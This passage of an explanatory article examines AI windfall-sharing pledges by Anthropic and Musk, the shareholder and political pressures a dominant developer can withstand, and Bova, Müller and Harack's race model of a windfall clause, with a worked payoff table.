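Shares do little to make a pledge visible if the company keeps control of them. Phil Buchanan of the Center for Effective Philanthropy told Boston 25 News that Anthropic's plans were hard to talk about because they were "all so abstract".

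Still, a rival can copy an announcement before anyone has paid anything. Musk answered Anthropic's announcement within a day with a promise of his own, but he ignored the 5%.

### Penalties a leader can absorb

Disapproval hurts a firm that hasn't signed a pledge only if the firm depends on the people who disapprove. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that goodwill is most valuable to highly visible companies that deal directly with customers. A developer far ahead of its rivals might sell mainly to businesses that have no alternative supplier, or keep its best system for its own use.

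They worry that such a company could escape even a contract it had signed. It would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world, and might defeat the distributor in court or bribe and threaten judges and lawmakers. They suggest safeguards such as making the company pay the distributor's legal fees and giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the company in litigation. If the company had never signed, its critics would have no contract to enforce.

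A founder with enough votes can also ignore other shareholders. Musk controlled about 85% of the votes at SpaceX before it listed in June 2026, because he held around 94% of the shares that carry ten votes each, according to Mint's *How SpaceX's IPO cements Elon Musk's grip on the company*. If he kept that share of the votes, he could defeat a resolution on sharing even if every other shareholder backed it. Shareholders would also find it hard to sue. A provision of Texas law blocks suits by those who together own less than 3% of SpaceX's stock, which was worth about $53 billion at the listing price, and an arbitration rule restricts class actions.

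Tesla's shareholders had more power than SpaceX's because each Tesla share carried one vote. An investor with nine shares sued over Musk's 2018 pay package and won, although a higher court later restored the package. Musk said in 2025 that he wanted enough control over Tesla to steer it, but that shareholders should be able to remove him if he went "crazy". SpaceX's shareholders can't remove him. Americans for Financial Reform, an advocacy group, complains that founders and large investors at OpenAI and Anthropic also leave ordinary shareholders little say, though it concedes it lacks full information. The complaint about founders is less convincing for Anthropic, where a trust elects most of the directors.

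Customers have had limited success in penalising one of Musk's companies. Advertisers left the social media platform X after he bought it, though some later returned. Its advertising revenue fell by $595 million in 2024, according to Semafor. A chief executive who answered to many shareholders might have lost his job over such a fall, but an owner as rich as Musk can absorb it.

Control can also make a founder easier to win over. Musk needed nobody's vote to offer his own shares, and neither did Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan when they pledged 99% of their Facebook shares, then worth about $45 billion, in 2015. Similarly, Bolton and Kacperczyk found that companies with more concentrated ownership were more likely than others in their industry to commit to climate targets. Campaigners who want a sharing pledge from a founder-controlled company have only one person to persuade, so it matters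 a great deal whose opinion the founder values.

Even Musk depends on a few large customers. The US government provides a fifth of SpaceX's revenue and could make sharing a condition of its contracts. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power over three years, so in principle it could demand the same. But Anthropic is spending that $45 billion because computing power is scarce, so it is poorly placed to impose terms.

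### The threat of a law

A dominant developer would find a tax harder to ignore than criticism. The tax in Senator Sanders's bill would create a $7 trillion fund and distribute 5% of its value each year, according to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence IPOs shift the paradigm*. That would be about $350 billion a year, or roughly $1,000 per American. Public worry about AI and jobs may also be growing. In a June Pew survey cited in the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX, Anthropic plan to share wealth with the public* (2026), 71% of American adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next two decades, up from 64% in 2024.

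The threat is still fairly weak. At least a dozen Republican offices in Congress opposed Trump's suggestion that the government take stakes in AI companies, according to Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power*. Rich founders can also spend heavily on politics. KSL's *Musk pledges go give a share of his SpaceX company* reports that Musk gave more than $276 million between July and mid-October to try to preserve Republican majorities in Congress. His reasons may have had nothing to do with sharing, but the sum is about one five-thousandth of what signing the Clause would cost the favourite in the table above. A developer in that position could spend many times as much as Musk did to stop a tax and still save money.

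A leading developer in China would answer to another government, and might care little what American voters or engineers thought. The Chinese company law that O'Keefe and colleagues describe tells companies to "bear social responsibilities" and accept supervision by the government and the public. They stress that they aren't experts on Chinese law and call the provision aspirational, not enforceable. Still, some local governments ask companies directly for donations or give donors credit towards official certificates of responsibility. A Chinese developer might share a good deal because its government wanted it to, regardless of American pledges. The government would then probably have a large say in who received the money.

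### One refusal among a few developers

Because there are so few leading developers, a single company can block a pledge that requires all of them to agree. If six developers each have an independent 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that all six agree is only 53%.

But one signature can also matter a great deal. Suppose one developer has a 50% chance of earning the windfall and five others have a 10% chance each. The favourite's signature would cover as much of the expected windfall as the other five together. Rivals are likely to notice a large company's promise, as Musk's quick reply to Anthropic suggests. So far, though, Google, Meta and Microsoft have made no comparable promise.

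*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses a mathematical model to examine when every firm would want to join. In its version of the Clause, no firm owes anything unless all the competitors sign, so no firm has to risk going first, and none can stay out while its rivals pay.

They add this clause to Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's earlier model of a race to build AI powerful enough to transform society. Each firm starts with a certain capability and chooses how much safety to build in, on a scale from 0 to 1. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding a disaster that would leave every firm with nothing. Firms are therefore tempted to cut safety to win.

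The Clause reduces the temptation because the winner keeps less, which narrows the gap between winning and losing. The table applies Bova and colleagues' formulas to a race between two firms that know each other's capabilities. Each firm values keeping the whole windfall at 1, seeing it all go to good causes at 0.6, and seeing its rival keep it all at 0.5. The leader's capability is 0.2 higher than its rival's.

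| Share of the windfall pledged | Chance of avoiding disaster | Expected value to the winner | Expected value to the loser |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 64% | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| 71% | 100% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Both firms do better with any of these pledges than with none, because the winner gives up part of its prize but is much more likely to have one. Bova and colleagues find that firms have more reason to join when the race is more dangerous, for instance because there are more competitors or the firms' capabilities are closer.

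They also conclude that firms that joined before anyone knew who was ahead would rarely want to leave later. The leader in the table would like to reduce a 100% pledge to 71%, but would still prefer the full pledge to none.

Bova and colleagues overstate how much their formulas support this conclusion. If the leader is 0.5 ahead instead of 0.2, it can be completely safe and still win. It would then get the full value of 1 without a clause, but only 0.6 if it pledged everything. They acknowledge that a leader who is already safe has nothing to gain, but their assumptions make large leads common. In their main example, capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. With the values used in the table, the leader of a two-firm race would prefer no clause to a 100% pledge about 72% of the time. With six firms, leads are usually smaller and the figure is about 38%. So a court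 might well have to hold the winner to an early clause, and if the firms waited until the leader was that far ahead, it would refuse to sign.

The result also depends on how much firms value the good causes. A value of 0.6 means a company cares about a donated dollar 60% as much as a dollar it keeps, which seems high for most shareholders. If the leader valued a donated dollar at 10 cents, it would accept a clause only when its risk of disaster without it was at least 89%.

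The Clause is more attractive under the simplifying assumptions that only one firm can win, that disaster hurts all firms equally, and that nobody can earn a windfall without risking disaster. A developer that thought its AI was safe, or that expected to survive an accident better than its rivals, would have less reason to join. If several companies could share the market, coming second would hurt less, so firms would be less tempted to risk disaster even without the Clause.

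This clause also never binds an outsider, because the contract takes effect only if all six developers sign. They could instead agree that five signatures are enough. The contract would then survive one refusal, but if the company that refused went on to win, it would keep its entire windfall.
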